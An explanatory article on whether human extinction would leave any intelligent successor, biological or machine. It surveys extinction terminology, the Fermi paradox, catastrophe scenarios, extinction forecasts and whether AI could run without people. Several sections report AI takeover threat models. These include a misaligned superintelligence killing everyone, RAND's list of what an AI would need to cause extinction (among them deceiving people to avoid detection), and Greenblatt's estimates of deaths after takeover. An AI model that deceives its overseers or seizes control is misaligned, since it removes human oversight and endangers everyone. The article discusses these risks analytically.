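# Could human extinction leave the galaxy without any intelligent successor?

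## What would count as extinction with no intelligent successor?

Human extinction is the permanent disappearance of *Homo sapiens*, the only surviving species of human. Most writing on the subject deals with what could cause it, how likely it is and how bad it would be. A further question is whether anything from Earth, biological or artificial, would carry on a technological civilisation once people were gone, and whether it would ever reach other stars.

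For much of Western history, few people thought humanity could die out. The philosopher Émile Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, traces this to two beliefs. One was the "Great Chain of Being", the idea that nature's order was so perfect that no link in it could go missing, which the French naturalist Georges Cuvier and others discredited in the early 1800s. The other was the Christian expectation that eternal life would follow the end of this world. Nuclear weapons later made extinction a practical worry, and artificial intelligence (AI) has added a possibility that earlier writers on nuclear war had little reason to consider, that machines might keep going without the people who built them.

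An *intelligent successor* is any being or machine of Earthly origin that outlasts humans or arises after them and can sustain a technological civilisation. Forests and insects do not qualify, nor does a computer that only keeps running until its power fails.

### Four outcomes of a catastrophe

A disaster on the largest scale could end in several ways, and writers on the subject often run them together.

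Civilisation might collapse while people survive. In his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*, the philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity. Such a war would leave about 80 million of today's 8 billion people alive. A species needs a minimum viable population, below which it has too little genetic diversity to persist. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, gives a range for humans of 150 to 40,000. The number of survivors in Parfit's war would be 2,000 times the top of that range. Famine could still kill them all, but otherwise their descendants might rebuild civilisation.

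People might die out while machines continue. Torres describes an artificial superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, that kills everyone on Earth within a week by means nobody understands, then harvests the atoms in their bodies for its own purposes. Such a system would be a *misaligned AI*, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend and would reject. Torres doubts this will happen and uses the scenario only to study its ethics. To last without people, the machines would have to run their own power stations, chip factories and robots.

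People might die out and another species might later build a civilisation, though nobody has shown that this is likely. Suppose a laboratory releases a pathogen that infects only humans and kills all of them. The machines stop, but chimpanzees, crows and octopuses live on much as before. Millions of years later, the descendants of one of these animals develop tools, then farming, then metalwork.

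Human extinction might also leave no intelligent successor. A war could kill every person, wreck the industry that computers depend on and wipe out most large animals, and another tool-making species might never evolve in the time Earth has left. Life could go on in great variety without any species ever building a radio.

### Terminal and final extinction

Torres (2023) gives names to the most important of these differences in the Salon article *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*. *Terminal extinction* means that our species disappears forever, and *final extinction* adds the condition that it has no successors to take its place. Truthdig's *A Tale of Two Extinctions*, also by Torres, gives genetically modified humanoids and superintelligent AIs as examples of successors. A terminal extinction is therefore not final if such a successor replaces us. Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism,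 the Familiar Face of Eugenics* gives the example of our species perishing next year with nothing to replace it, which would be a final extinction.

Torres points out that an AI that killed everyone would be a successor, so the result would be terminal extinction without final extinction. Torres uses a third term, *normative extinction*, for cases in which successors exist but lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness. An AI that cared only about making paperclips would cause this kind of extinction. The term is useful in ethics but not for judging whether the galaxy would stay empty, because unconscious paperclip-makers could settle as many planets as conscious successors could.

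Older writing can mislead readers because it may use these terms differently. In a comment under Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres used "terminal extinction" to mean humanity disappearing without successors, which is what "final extinction" means in the later work.

The word "human" is also ambiguous. Torres quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of humanity as "Earth-originating intelligent life". Under that definition, an AI that exterminated *Homo sapiens* would belong to humanity, so human extinction would not have occurred. The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill also extend "human" to non-biological descendants, provided that these have at least our moral status. Torres objects that two people can agree that "human extinction should be avoided" while one wants to preserve our species and the other hopes to see it replaced.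 Torres makes this objection as part of a wider and often polemical attack on Silicon Valley's futurists, but the ambiguity is real. Defining humans as members of *Homo sapiens*, and anything that comes after them as a successor, avoids it.

Torres's examples are all things that humanity becomes or makes, so it is unclear whether an unrelated species that evolved ten million years later would prevent an extinction from being final. Such a species does count as an "intelligent successor" as defined above.

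| Outcome | Terminal extinction? | Final extinction? | Could a civilisation from Earth still reach the stars? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse with survivors | No | No | Yes, if the survivors rebuild |
| Machines continue | Yes | No | Yes, if the machines leave the solar system |
| Another species builds a civilisation | Yes | Depends on who counts as a successor | Yes, after a very long gap |
| Nothing intelligent follows | Yes | Yes | No |

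### Existential catastrophe

An *existential catastrophe*, a term that overlaps with extinction, is an event that permanently destroys humanity's long-term potential, whether or not everyone dies. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in the research review *Extinction of the human species*, describes existential risks as threats of the premature extinction of "Earth-originating intelligent life" or of permanent and drastic damage to its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord treats extinction as one of three main types of existential catastrophe, according to EA Forum's *Human extinction*. A collapse from which the survivors never recover would be an existential catastrophe without extinction. For example, a few million farmers might live on for as long as the planet allows but never build another rocket.

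Human extinction would not necessarily leave the galaxy empty. If an AI killed its makers and then settled the Milky Way, it would have destroyed everything humanity hoped for, but the galaxy would be full of its machines. Some transhumanists, who want humanity to use technology to become something greater, think our species could die out without tragedy once it had produced worthy descendants.

Parfit's thought experiment explains why so many writers on extinction care about what comes afterwards. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills 100%, and asked which step makes the greater difference. Most people choose the step from peace to 99%. Parfit chose the step from 99% to 100%, because only the death of everyone rules out all future people and whatever good their lives would contain. Torres disagrees, arguing that extinction is bad only because of the suffering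 and early deaths it involves. This disagreement about value leaves open whether anything would follow us.

### The Fermi paradox and two claims about emptiness

The *Fermi paradox* is the tension between the many places where civilisations could have arisen and the absence of any sign of one. It is named after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who discussed the matter with colleagues in 1950. In *The Great Filter*, the economist Robin Hanson (1998) argues that because space near us seems dead, any given piece of dead matter must have an astronomically low chance of giving rise to life that expands and lasts. The *Great Filter* is whatever makes that chance so low. The steps from a suitable star system to a settled galaxy include the first self-copying molecules, complex cells, many-celled bodies, tool-using intelligence and travel to other stars, and at least one step must be very hard to pass.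 Hanson concludes that evidence of extraterrestrials would probably be bad news, because the easier it was for life to reach our stage, the more of the filter is likely to lie ahead of us.

The claim that the galaxy might stay empty for good if humanity died out sounds like the claim that it looks empty now because civilisations elsewhere died out, but the two need different evidence.

The claim about our own extinction and the claim about past extinctions could each be true without the other. If intelligence has only ever arisen on Earth, our extinction might well leave the galaxy without any, but extinctions elsewhere would not explain why we have detected no other civilisations, because none would have existed. The claim about the past requires that many civilisations arose and that almost all of them ended without leaving machines or other successors that spread. That could be true even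 if our own extinction turned out differently, for instance because an AI built on Earth was a rare exception and did spread.

People who mix the two claims can end up relying on conflicting assumptions. Torres describes an "argument from cosmic significance", in which our extinction would be a special loss because the universe will never produce any other moral agents (beings able to choose between right and wrong). This argument depends on our being alone. It therefore conflicts with the idea that we see no sign of other civilisations because a long series of them died out, since those civilisations presumably had moral agents too.

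### A chain of four conditions

An *empty galaxy* is a Milky Way in which no civilisation, biological or machine, ever spreads widely among the stars. For human extinction to end in one, four things have to be true together:

P(empty galaxy) = P(every human dies) × P(no machine line survives and spreads, given that) × P(no later Earth species does, given both) × P(no outside civilisation does, given all three)

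P stands for "the probability that". This is the chain rule of probability. The chance that several things all happen equals the chance of the first, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on, with each chance conditional on all the earlier things happening. The rule is exact and does not require the conditions to be independent.

"Every human dies" includes people on the Moon or Mars, and means they die before humans have settled other star systems. A genetically modified species descended from us would count as a "later Earth species". The left-hand side covers only the emptiness that follows human extinction. If people survived forever on Earth and never left, the galaxy would be just as empty, but this product leaves out that case.

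Because the four factors multiply, the route is likely only if all of them are high, and a single factor near zero makes it improbable.

The machine factor hides a division of its own. Machines can fail to spread in two ways that exclude each other, so their probabilities add:

P(no machine line survives and spreads, given extinction) = P(machines die out, given extinction) + P(machines survive but stay home, given extinction)

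"Die out" here includes the case in which no machines able to live without people ever existed. If the machines die out, they leave no successor. If they survive and stay home, the galaxy is empty but Earth has an intelligent successor, perhaps for billions of years. The same division applies to a later species, which might build cities and never leave the planet. Extinction with no intelligent successor in the strict sense therefore has a shorter and more demanding chain:

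P(no successor) = P(every human dies) × P(machines die out, given that) × P(no later Earth species builds a civilisation, given both)

This version does not count civilisations from other stars as successors to anyone on Earth, so humanity could go extinct without a successor even if other civilisations later filled the galaxy.

### Why the factors are conditional

The phrase "given that" matters because the way people die affects what else survives. A pathogen that infects only humans would leave machines and apes unharmed, though whether factories kept working would depend on how much they still relied on people. A war that killed everyone would probably wreck power grids and chip plants, and the resulting fires and cold could also kill the apes.

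A small model shows the size of the error that comes from ignoring this. Suppose that these are the only two causes of extinction, and that war accounts for a share *w* of the cases. Machines fail to survive and spread with probability *a* after the pathogen and *b* after the war. Later species fail with probability *c* after the pathogen and *d* after the war. If the two failures are independent once the cause is known, the probability that both happen, given extinction, is

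(1 − *w*)*ac* + *wbd*

Someone who worked out the average failure rate for machines and the average for later species, and then multiplied the two averages, would miss this figure by

*w*(1 − *w*)(*b* − *a*)(*d* − *c*)

The careless method gives too low an answer whenever war is worse than the pathogen for both machines and animals. If war always ends both lines and the pathogen ends neither, the right answer is *w*, but the careless method gives *w*². This is because learning that the machines had perished would make war more likely to have been the cause of human extinction, which would worsen the outlook for the apes.

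Misaligned AI could make human extinction more likely but the extinction of machines less likely, because an AI that killed everyone would still exist afterwards, at least if it could maintain itself. The larger the share of possible extinctions that AI would cause, the less one can assume that human extinction would leave Earth without machines. An AI that survived and stayed on Earth might also prevent any later intelligent species from arising by occupying the land.

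The factor for outside civilisations is conditional on the rest because our fate would be evidence about theirs, even though no war on Earth would affect a planet thousands of light years away. If humanity and all its machines perished from a cause that any technological species is likely to face, that would be some reason to expect the same end elsewhere.

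## Which catastrophes could kill every human being?

The first condition in the chain is the death of every human, which is much harder to bring about than the death of most. According to ÓhÉigeartaigh, a catastrophe would have to kill almost everyone across the very different environments in which people live, and leave the few survivors unable to support themselves or have children. It would also have to outpace our ability to understand and respond to it.

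Willis, Narayanan and colleagues (2024), in an assessment for the American research organisation RAND, distinguish global catastrophic risks, which could seriously set back civilisation worldwide, from existential risks, which could end in human extinction. Their use of "existential" is narrower than in "existential catastrophe" as defined above.

### The last one per cent

A disaster that killed 99% of humanity would leave 80 million survivors, more than the population of the Roman Empire. They would have warehouses full of food and tools, and they would know about crop rotation, germs and better ploughs than any Roman farmer had. They may have survived because they are immune to the disease or live far from where the bombs fell, so something else would have to kill them for humanity to go extinct.

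In *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would cause human extinction?*, Luisa Rodriguez considers three disasters. The mildest kills half of humanity but spares roads, power lines and the climate. If civilisation collapsed anyway, she expects survivors could live off existing stocks for one to ten years, and that tens of millions would survive indefinitely by farming, hunting and gathering. The second disaster kills 90% and brings a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks sunlight and cools the planet. The third kills 99.99%, leaving 800,000 people, but she still thinks extinction is "fairly unlikely". Her best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

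Much of her confidence comes from survivors being scattered in separate groups. If there are *n* groups, and each dies out with probability *q* regardless of what happens to the others, the chance that all die out is *qⁿ*. Suppose 8 million people survive and every group has a 99% chance of dying out. If they live in 800 groups of 10,000, the chance of extinction is 0.99⁸⁰⁰, or about 1 in 3,000. It rises to 45% for 80 groups of 100,000 and to 92% for eight groups of a million, but the last figure requires believing that a million people with a whole region to live in would almost certainly all die.

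As Rodriguez acknowledges, the sum gives too low an answer if the groups' fates are linked. A drought in one valley does nothing to people on another continent, but some causes would reach every group. If *c* is the probability of a cause that kills all the groups together, the chance of extinction becomes

*c* + (1 − *c*)*qⁿ*

With 800 groups and a *c* of 5%, the answer is just over 5%. Almost all of that risk comes from the common cause, so the catastrophes to worry about are those that can reach people wherever they are.

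The Franklin Expedition is some reason to be less optimistic about survivors. Rodriguez describes how its more than 100 well-equipped explorers slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But she also estimates that one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers, who already know how to grow their own food. Her estimates of extinction risk cover only about a generation after the disaster and leave out a second catastrophe and a slow decline over centuries.

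### Asteroids and supervolcanoes

The asteroid that struck what is now Mexico 66 million years ago was about 10 kilometres across. Dust and soot dimmed the Sun, plants stopped growing, and about three-quarters of all species died out, including almost every land animal heavier than 25 kilograms. By body size alone, humans would be among the victims, but we have stored food, fishing fleets and sources of energy that do not need sunlight. Impacts on this scale happen about once in 100 million years, so the chance in any one century is about one in a million.

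A supervolcano would also darken the sky, mainly with sulphur compounds, but the evidence from past eruptions is more reassuring. The eruption of Toba, in Sumatra, about 74,000 years ago was one of the largest of the past two million years. *Homo sapiens* survived it with stone tools and a tiny fraction of today's population.

### RAND's study of three ways to kill everyone

Unlike an asteroid, an intelligent attacker could look for survivors. In *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon of RAND studied whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would want to. As Vermeer explains in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, they started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are so numerous, adaptable and widely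 spread. They then tried to disprove it. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction.

The team examined nuclear war, biological pathogens and climate change, since many people already regard these as threats to human existence.

A RAND team found "no plausible way" for AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons, according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity*. The world's nine nuclear powers have a little over 12,000 warheads. Even if an AI launched them all, the team concluded, some people would most likely survive the explosions, the fallout and the nuclear winter. There are too few warheads to contaminate all the world's farmland, and strikes on the places with the most to burn would still produce less ash than the dinosaur-killing asteroid did.

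The team worried more about pathogens. A disease that killed 99.99% of people alive today would leave more than 800,000 survivors, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But the team judged that engineered pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. An attacker's main obstacle would then be reaching the communities that cut themselves off once they understood what was happening. The team could not determine whether this was a likely route to extinction, but could not rule it out.

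Mirror-image bacteria, which do not yet exist, could threaten far more of life than the human diseases in the RAND scenario. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves, and all known organisms build their proteins and DNA from the same set. Scientists might one day make a bacterium from the opposite set. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by molecular shape and might miss it, and the viruses and microbes that control ordinary bacteria might not be able to attack it. In December 2024 a broad group of scientists warned that nobody should create such organisms, which they thought were at least a decade away. Animals and plants depend on the same molecular shapes as we do, so an outbreak could spread through farms, forests and wildlife. A remote village could turn away infected visitors but do little about contaminated soil. Nobody knows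 whether such an outbreak would kill every human.

The RAND team found that ordinary warming would not kill everyone, even if AI sped it up, because people could move as far as the poles. But someone could heat the planet deliberately, using industrial gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred megatons of these gases, less than the weight of plastic made each year, could leave nowhere on Earth fit for humans. The RAND team called this a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of their hypothesis, though they were unsure what part AI would play in it. In the formula above, this is a common cause, because the heat would reach every group of survivors.

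From the three scenarios the authors drew a list of four things that an AI would need in order to wipe out humanity:

- the objective of causing extinction
- control over key physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants
- the ability to persuade or deceive people for long enough to avoid detection
- the ability to keep operating without human maintainers, since it would still have to deal with survivors after society collapsed

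In their view, an AI that lacked any one of these would fail, and none of the scenarios could come about by accident. Even so, Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps without meaning to.

According to the study, however, an attacker might combine several methods, so that no single one would have to kill everybody, and a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. Vermeer concludes that extinction by AI would be very hard to achieve but is not absurd to imagine. He opposes shutting down AI development over such an uncertain danger. He would rather see fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the most potent greenhouse gases, better surveillance for pandemics and more research on AI safety.

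### An AI with no deadline

Critics of the RAND study reply that an AI would not need to kill everyone to take control. In May 1940, for example, German bombers killed about a thousand people in Rotterdam, and the Dutch army, defending a country of nine million, surrendered almost at once. Once in control, the critics argue, the AI could kill the survivors at any time. They also object that an AI much smarter than its makers could use methods other than the three the RAND team studied.

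Unlimited time would make two of RAND's four requirements much easier to meet. An AI that already governed the world would not need to hide its plans, and it could have people build the machines that would later replace them. But the reply does not show that an AI could take control, or that an AI able to kill everyone would do so, which would depend on its goals.

Ryan Greenblatt tries to quantify this last step in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. If misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, he expects about half of the people alive at the time to die, and he puts the chance of literal human extinction within 300 years at about 25%.

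Most of the 25% comes from industrial expansion, which Greenblatt gives a 15% chance of killing everyone. AIs that covered the planet with factories and power stations might boil the oceans or strip the living world for materials, and humans would die as a side effect. He does not go higher because even a slight preference for human survival might be enough for the AIs to keep people alive. Doing so would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources they could eventually reach. He adds about 4% for AIs that actively want humans dead, and about 5% for the takeover itself killing everyone.

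Greenblatt and the RAND team disagree about whether extinction requires intent. The RAND team thinks it is plausible only if someone is trying to cause it. Greenblatt thinks the most likely route requires only an AI that is indifferent to humans and builds a great deal. RAND's argument is convincing for weapons, which would have to reach every hiding place. It is weaker for an industry that changes the whole planet, which would be another common cause.

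One commenter on Redwood Research's page thinks Greenblatt's figure is too low, and gives no more than a 10–15% chance that an AI would care about humans even a little after taking over. The commenter argues that training good enough to produce real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover too. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform*, Levin doubts Greenblatt's picture of people simply dying in the path of expanding industry, because he thinks they would fight back. He therefore expects either relatively few deaths or extinction.

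### What each catastrophe would leave standing

The later conditions in the chain depend on how people die. *Not all x-risk is the same*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, sorts catastrophes by what they would leave alive, up to disasters that end all life on Earth. The table below uses a similar approach but includes machines as well as living things. It assumes that each catastrophe kills every human, and its entries are rough judgements.

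| Catastrophe | Could it kill everyone? | Power grids and factories | Large animals | Complex life as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid of 10 km or more | Perhaps, through years of darkness and hunger | In ruins near the impact, idle elsewhere | Almost all die | Survives, with most species gone |
| Supervolcano | Very unlikely | Under ash in one region, idle elsewhere | Most die | Survives, with heavy losses |
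| Nuclear war | Unlikely on its own | In ruins in the warring countries, idle elsewhere | Most die | Survives, with heavy losses |
| Engineered pathogen that infects only humans | Possibly, if it or something else reaches isolated groups | Intact but without staff | Unharmed | Unharmed |
| Mirror-image bacteria | Unknown | Intact but without staff | Many species at risk | At risk, to an unknown degree |
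| Deliberate heating | Yes, on a large enough scale | Intact at first but without staff | Most die, at least on land | Probably survives in part |
| AI takeover | Yes, through intent or indifference | Still running, if the AI can maintain them | Anything from unharmed to extinct | Could vanish if industry consumed the living world |

For asteroids, volcanoes and nuclear winters, assuming that everyone dies greatly changes the other columns. People with food stores and heated shelters can outlast a winter that kills every wild elephant, so a winter long enough to kill those people too would probably kill most other large animals first. Human extinction from a disease that infects only humans would not imply that other large animals had died.

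### Estimates of extinction risk by cause

Toby Ord gave the best-known estimates by cause in his 2020 book *The Precipice*. They are for existential catastrophe over roughly the following century, so they include futures in which people survive without any hope of recovery. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, asked about extinction itself, which it defined as a human population below 5,000. The 169 participants were a mixture of subject experts and superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events over short periods. They worked in teams and tried to persuade one another. Rose Hadshar and the institute later set the tournament's results beside Ord's figures:

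| Cause | Ord: existential catastrophe by 2120 | Superforecasters: over 10% of people die within five years, by 2100 | Superforecasters: extinction by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 2.13% | 0.38% |
| Engineered pathogens | 3.3% | 0.8% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 4% | 0.074% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.0018% |
| Other natural causes | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.0043% |
| All causes | 16.67% | 9.05% | 1% |

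The superforecasters' figures are medians, and those for pathogens come from a separate survey after the tournament. Dividing the last column by the one before it gives a rough idea of how often these forecasters expected a catastrophe to lead to extinction. The result is about 1 in 50 for nuclear war, 1 in 80 for engineered pathogens and 1 in 6 for AI. They thought a nuclear catastrophe was more likely than an AI catastrophe, but that AI was five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. The AI experts in the tournament were more pessimistic, with medians of 12% for an AI catastrophe and 3% for extinction by AI, or 1 in 4.

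There are good reasons to distrust all of these numbers. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert gave a 6% chance of extinction by 2100 from all causes, six times the superforecasters' figure. Months of argument did not close the gap. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high ones for pathogens and nuclear weapons, which suggests that their answers reflected their general outlook as well as evidence about each threat.

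The essay *Is it so much to ask* finds similar problems in other forecasts. In a 2023 survey, experts gave a higher probability to extinction or disempowerment through loss of control of AI than to the same outcome from AI advances in general, even though the second category includes the first. Users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100, while another set of questions there implied a chance of about 12% that the population would fall by more than 95%. The essay treats the Metaculus figures as contradictory, but they can both be true, because a 95% fall would leave 400 million people, far more than the number at which Rodriguez thinks extinction becomes likely. The essay ends with its author's own guesses for existential catastrophe by 2100: 50% for AI, 1% for an engineered pandemic and 0.3% for nuclear war.

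The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and opinion about AI has shifted since. Experts surveyed in April and May 2026 for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave an 11% chance that by 2040 AI would matter as much as the rise of humans did. The scale measures importance, not harm. The survey also asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that beats 90th-percentile professionals at nearly all non-physical work. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed and, if so, a 75% chance that this would happen by 2065. Multiplying the two gives about a 60% chance of AGI by 2065.

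That matters because the 2022 forecasters thought extinction was more likely if AGI arrived. In a survey after the tournament, the experts' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 2% to 6% when they assumed AGI by 2070, and the superforecasters' rose from 0.225% to 1%. Multiplying the experts' 6% by the newer 60% gives 3.6%. This is only a rough guide, because the two surveys had different participants and the older one defined AGI more strictly, as AI that could fully replace human labour.

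Higher estimates, often called "p(doom)", circulate in public. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, says 10–20%, and Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has said 10–25% for a catastrophic outcome. Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has said 99.99%. Hinton calls such figures wild guesses. Axios notes that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control over society.

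To turn a forecast of AI takeover into one of extinction, it has to be multiplied by the chance that a takeover kills everyone:

P(extinction through AI takeover) = P(takeover) × P(extinction, given takeover)

If the chance of a takeover is 20%, and Greenblatt is right that a takeover would have a 25% chance of causing extinction, then the chance of extinction by this route is 5%.

The superforecasters consider nuclear war the most likely cause of a disaster that kills more than 10% of people, but AI the most likely cause of extinction. Ord also ranks AI as the largest source of existential risk. AI accounts for about 60% of his total, and for about four-fifths of the sum of the superforecasters' separate extinction estimates. If these estimates are even roughly right, powerful machines would probably already exist when a catastrophe that killed every human began.

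## Could machines keep going if people were gone?

Powerful machines that existed when people died out would be a successor only if they could run without people. The simplest case is a plague that infects only humans. IEEE-USA InSight's *PES Report Ensuring Service Continuity During the Pandemic* quotes a 2010 report by the US Department of Energy and the body that oversees the reliability of North America's grid. The 2010 report described pandemics as "people" events, which take away the staff who operate the grid but at first do no physical damage to it.

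### The first weeks after a plague

Today's AI systems run in data centres that draw most of their electricity from the grid. In *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, Una, a power-plant engineer writing for the website The Straight Dope, estimated how long North American power plants would run without operators.

Coal plants would stop first. Bulldozers push coal from an outdoor pile onto a conveyor, which fills bunkers that hold roughly 8 to 24 hours of fuel. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours. Una expected many coal plants to shut down automatically and disconnect from the grid within 12 to 18 hours. Gas plants would run until pipeline pressure fell, in one to three days. Nuclear plants carry more than a year's fuel but would probably shut down within a week, when some step required an operator. Hydroelectric dams might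 run for weeks.

The grid would fail sooner than its best plants. When plants drop out, the extra load slows the remaining generators, and the frequency of the current falls. Crump (2022), in *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*, describes how this nearly brought down the Texas grid in February 2021. The frequency stayed below 59.4 hertz, 1% under normal, for more than four minutes. After nine minutes, safety relays would have started disconnecting power plants. Operators saved the grid by cutting off customers.

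In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 North American power plants shut down within hours, even with operators at work. The operators isolated an "island" in western New York that kept nearly 6,000 megawatts running, and later used it to restart the rest. With no operators at all, Una expected most of the United States and Canada to be dark within 24 hours. Coal supplied half of US electricity when Una wrote, and gas has since replaced much of it, so the exact timing is out of date. But gas plants would last only a day or two longer.

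Many data centres have backup generators with enough fuel for a day or two, and sometimes more. When the fuel ran out, the chips would stop, and so would the pumps and fans that cool them. An AI without power is only a set of files and cannot switch itself back on. Restarting the grid would be hard even for an AI that still had power somewhere. Crump explains that the compressors that move gas, the signals that let coal trains run and the computers that control pipelines all need electricity.

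A slower plague would allow some preparation. Operators could cut off whole districts, ignore minor alarms and split the grid into islands. Coal plants keep about 45 to 60 days of fuel on site, which might last six months at low output. Dams could run until an essential part wore out. But Wormuth, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Electric Power Grids Under High-Absenteeism Pandemics*, warn that a utility could also lose knowledge held only by its staff if enough of them died. *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture* (2025) adds that most power plants need key equipment replaced regularly, and reports little precedent for running one without modern supply chains. A nuclear reactor at an Arctic base failed so often that its operators retired it early.

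Solar panels would outlast all of this, since they need no fuel and have almost no moving parts. They can work for 30 years, losing roughly half a per cent of their output each year. The electronics around them are less durable, and batteries wear out in about a decade. Many home systems also shut down when the grid does, to avoid electrocuting repair crews. Chips in storage have little to wear out, but the flash drives that hold an AI's files slowly lose data without power.

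| Equipment | How long it might last unattended | What would stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Phone-network batteries | 4–8 hours | No recharging |
| Coal plants | 12–18 hours | Unanswered alarms, empty bunkers |
| Gas plants | 1–3 days | Falling pipeline pressure |
| Data-centre generators | 1–2 days, sometimes longer | No fuel deliveries |
| Nuclear plants | A few days to a week | Steps that require an operator |
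| Hydroelectric dams | Days to weeks | A failed component |
| Solar panels | About 30 years | Slow wear, or failure of the attached electronics |
| Stored chips | Possibly decades | Damp, heat and dust |

The estimates of how long power plants would keep running assume that the grid stays up, which it probably would not. A year after the plague, there would still be billions of working solar panels and an enormous number of working chips, but someone or something would have to connect them.

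### What self-sufficiency would require

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, defines a *self-sufficient AI* population in *Self-sufficient AI* (2026). It consists of AI systems and the chips, power supply, factories and robots that support them, and it could go on making copies of itself indefinitely if every human suddenly died. The RAND team's fourth requirement, operating without human maintainers, is a weaker version of the same idea.

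The definition covers what has been built as well as what AI can do. An AI might be capable of running a power station through robots, but if people had kept doing that job themselves, the robots might not exist when people died out. Cotra allows that such an AI might still find a creative solution.

Machines would first need to keep the power on, so robots would have to maintain and eventually replace the power plants, lines and transformers that supply the chips. They would also have to look after the buildings that house the chips, since a leaking roof or a failed cooling pump can destroy a data centre that still has power.

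This would preserve the existing AIs but not let them multiply for long. They could at first fit more copies onto the same hardware by making their software more efficient, but then they would need new chips. Chipmaking begins with mining and depends on very pure quartz from a few specialised mines, partly for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon. The AIs would then have to grow the silicon into large crystals, slice these into wafers, and use lithography machines to print circuits on them with light. They would also have to make the vast number of precise parts in those machines, or find a simpler method.

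The new chips would need more buildings and power stations, and all of this work would take robots. The AIs would have to run factories to make the robots, including their motors, sensors, batteries and gears. Over longer periods they would exhaust some mines and have to find substitutes for whatever became scarce. They would also have to cope with heat and pollution from their own industry, and protect their equipment from geomagnetic storms, in which eruptions on the Sun disturb Earth's magnetic field and can damage power grids. Cotra thinks this would eventually take them well beyond today's science, perhaps to microscopic machines that copy themselves from common elements such as carbon and oxygen.

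No industry is close to this yet. In a later essay in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra points out that removing people from any major sector of the economy would still cut its output to zero. Modern farms have far better machines than medieval ones, but without farmers the combine harvesters would stand idle. In her terms, machines reach *adequacy* in a sector when they can first produce anything there by themselves, however badly. They reach *parity* when losing the AIs would slow the sector more than losing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would speed it up. She thinks AI is very close to adequacy in AI research and may already have reached it, but she expects it later in the production of chips, power and everything else that AI runs on.

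If a plague killed everyone, machines might keep going as long as they made parts faster than the old ones failed. An automated factory that made chips at a thousandth of the old rate would go out of business in today's economy, but with no people left it would have no competitors.

### How soon could it happen?

Cotra thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years of January 2026, and more likely than not will within ten. She debated the forecast in Asterisk magazine's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* with Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered self-driving cars and writes the newsletter Understanding AI. Lee gives such a population less than a 10% chance of existing within 20 years. His median estimate is 50 years, and he puts the chance that it never happens at 10 to 20%.

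These forecasts apply directly to the chain of conditions. If a plague killed everyone in 2036, Cotra would give machines more than a 50% chance of continuing. Lee would give them less than a 10% chance, even if the plague came in 2046.

Much of the disagreement is about robot bodies. Lee argues that a human hand has a huge number of touch sensors and can make very fine movements, and that no robot on sale comes near it. Robots can dance fairly easily but struggle to pick something up without crushing it. Clara Collier, the moderator, added an argument she attributed to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, that engineers don't even have sensors that can record what a hand feels, so they cannot collect the data to train a robot's sense of touch. Others answer that robots could use different sensors, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that are worse than eyes.

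Cotra suspects that robots have been held back more by their brains than by their bodies. Remote-controlled robots offer some support for this. Students have built fingerless ones for about $20,000 that can vacuum, make coffee and cook a meal when a person operates them. Lee concedes that robots with poor hands could do most tasks if they were cheap and reliable, perhaps after someone had redesigned the world's machines with bigger knobs.

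Lee worries more about repair. A prototype robot might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need fixing after a few days, while a human body can work for decades. His example is Starship, a company whose delivery robots are simple boxes on wheels. They worked well when he saw them six years earlier, and he wrote then that they seemed about to appear everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since, but its robots still aren't everywhere, and he suspects that maintenance costs are part of the reason.

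This is good evidence about how fast companies will adopt robots, and so about how many will exist when a catastrophe comes, but weaker evidence about what those robots could do afterwards. A robot that costs more than a human worker is a bad investment only while there are human workers to hire. With everyone dead, the relevant measure is how much robot labour it takes to keep one robot working.

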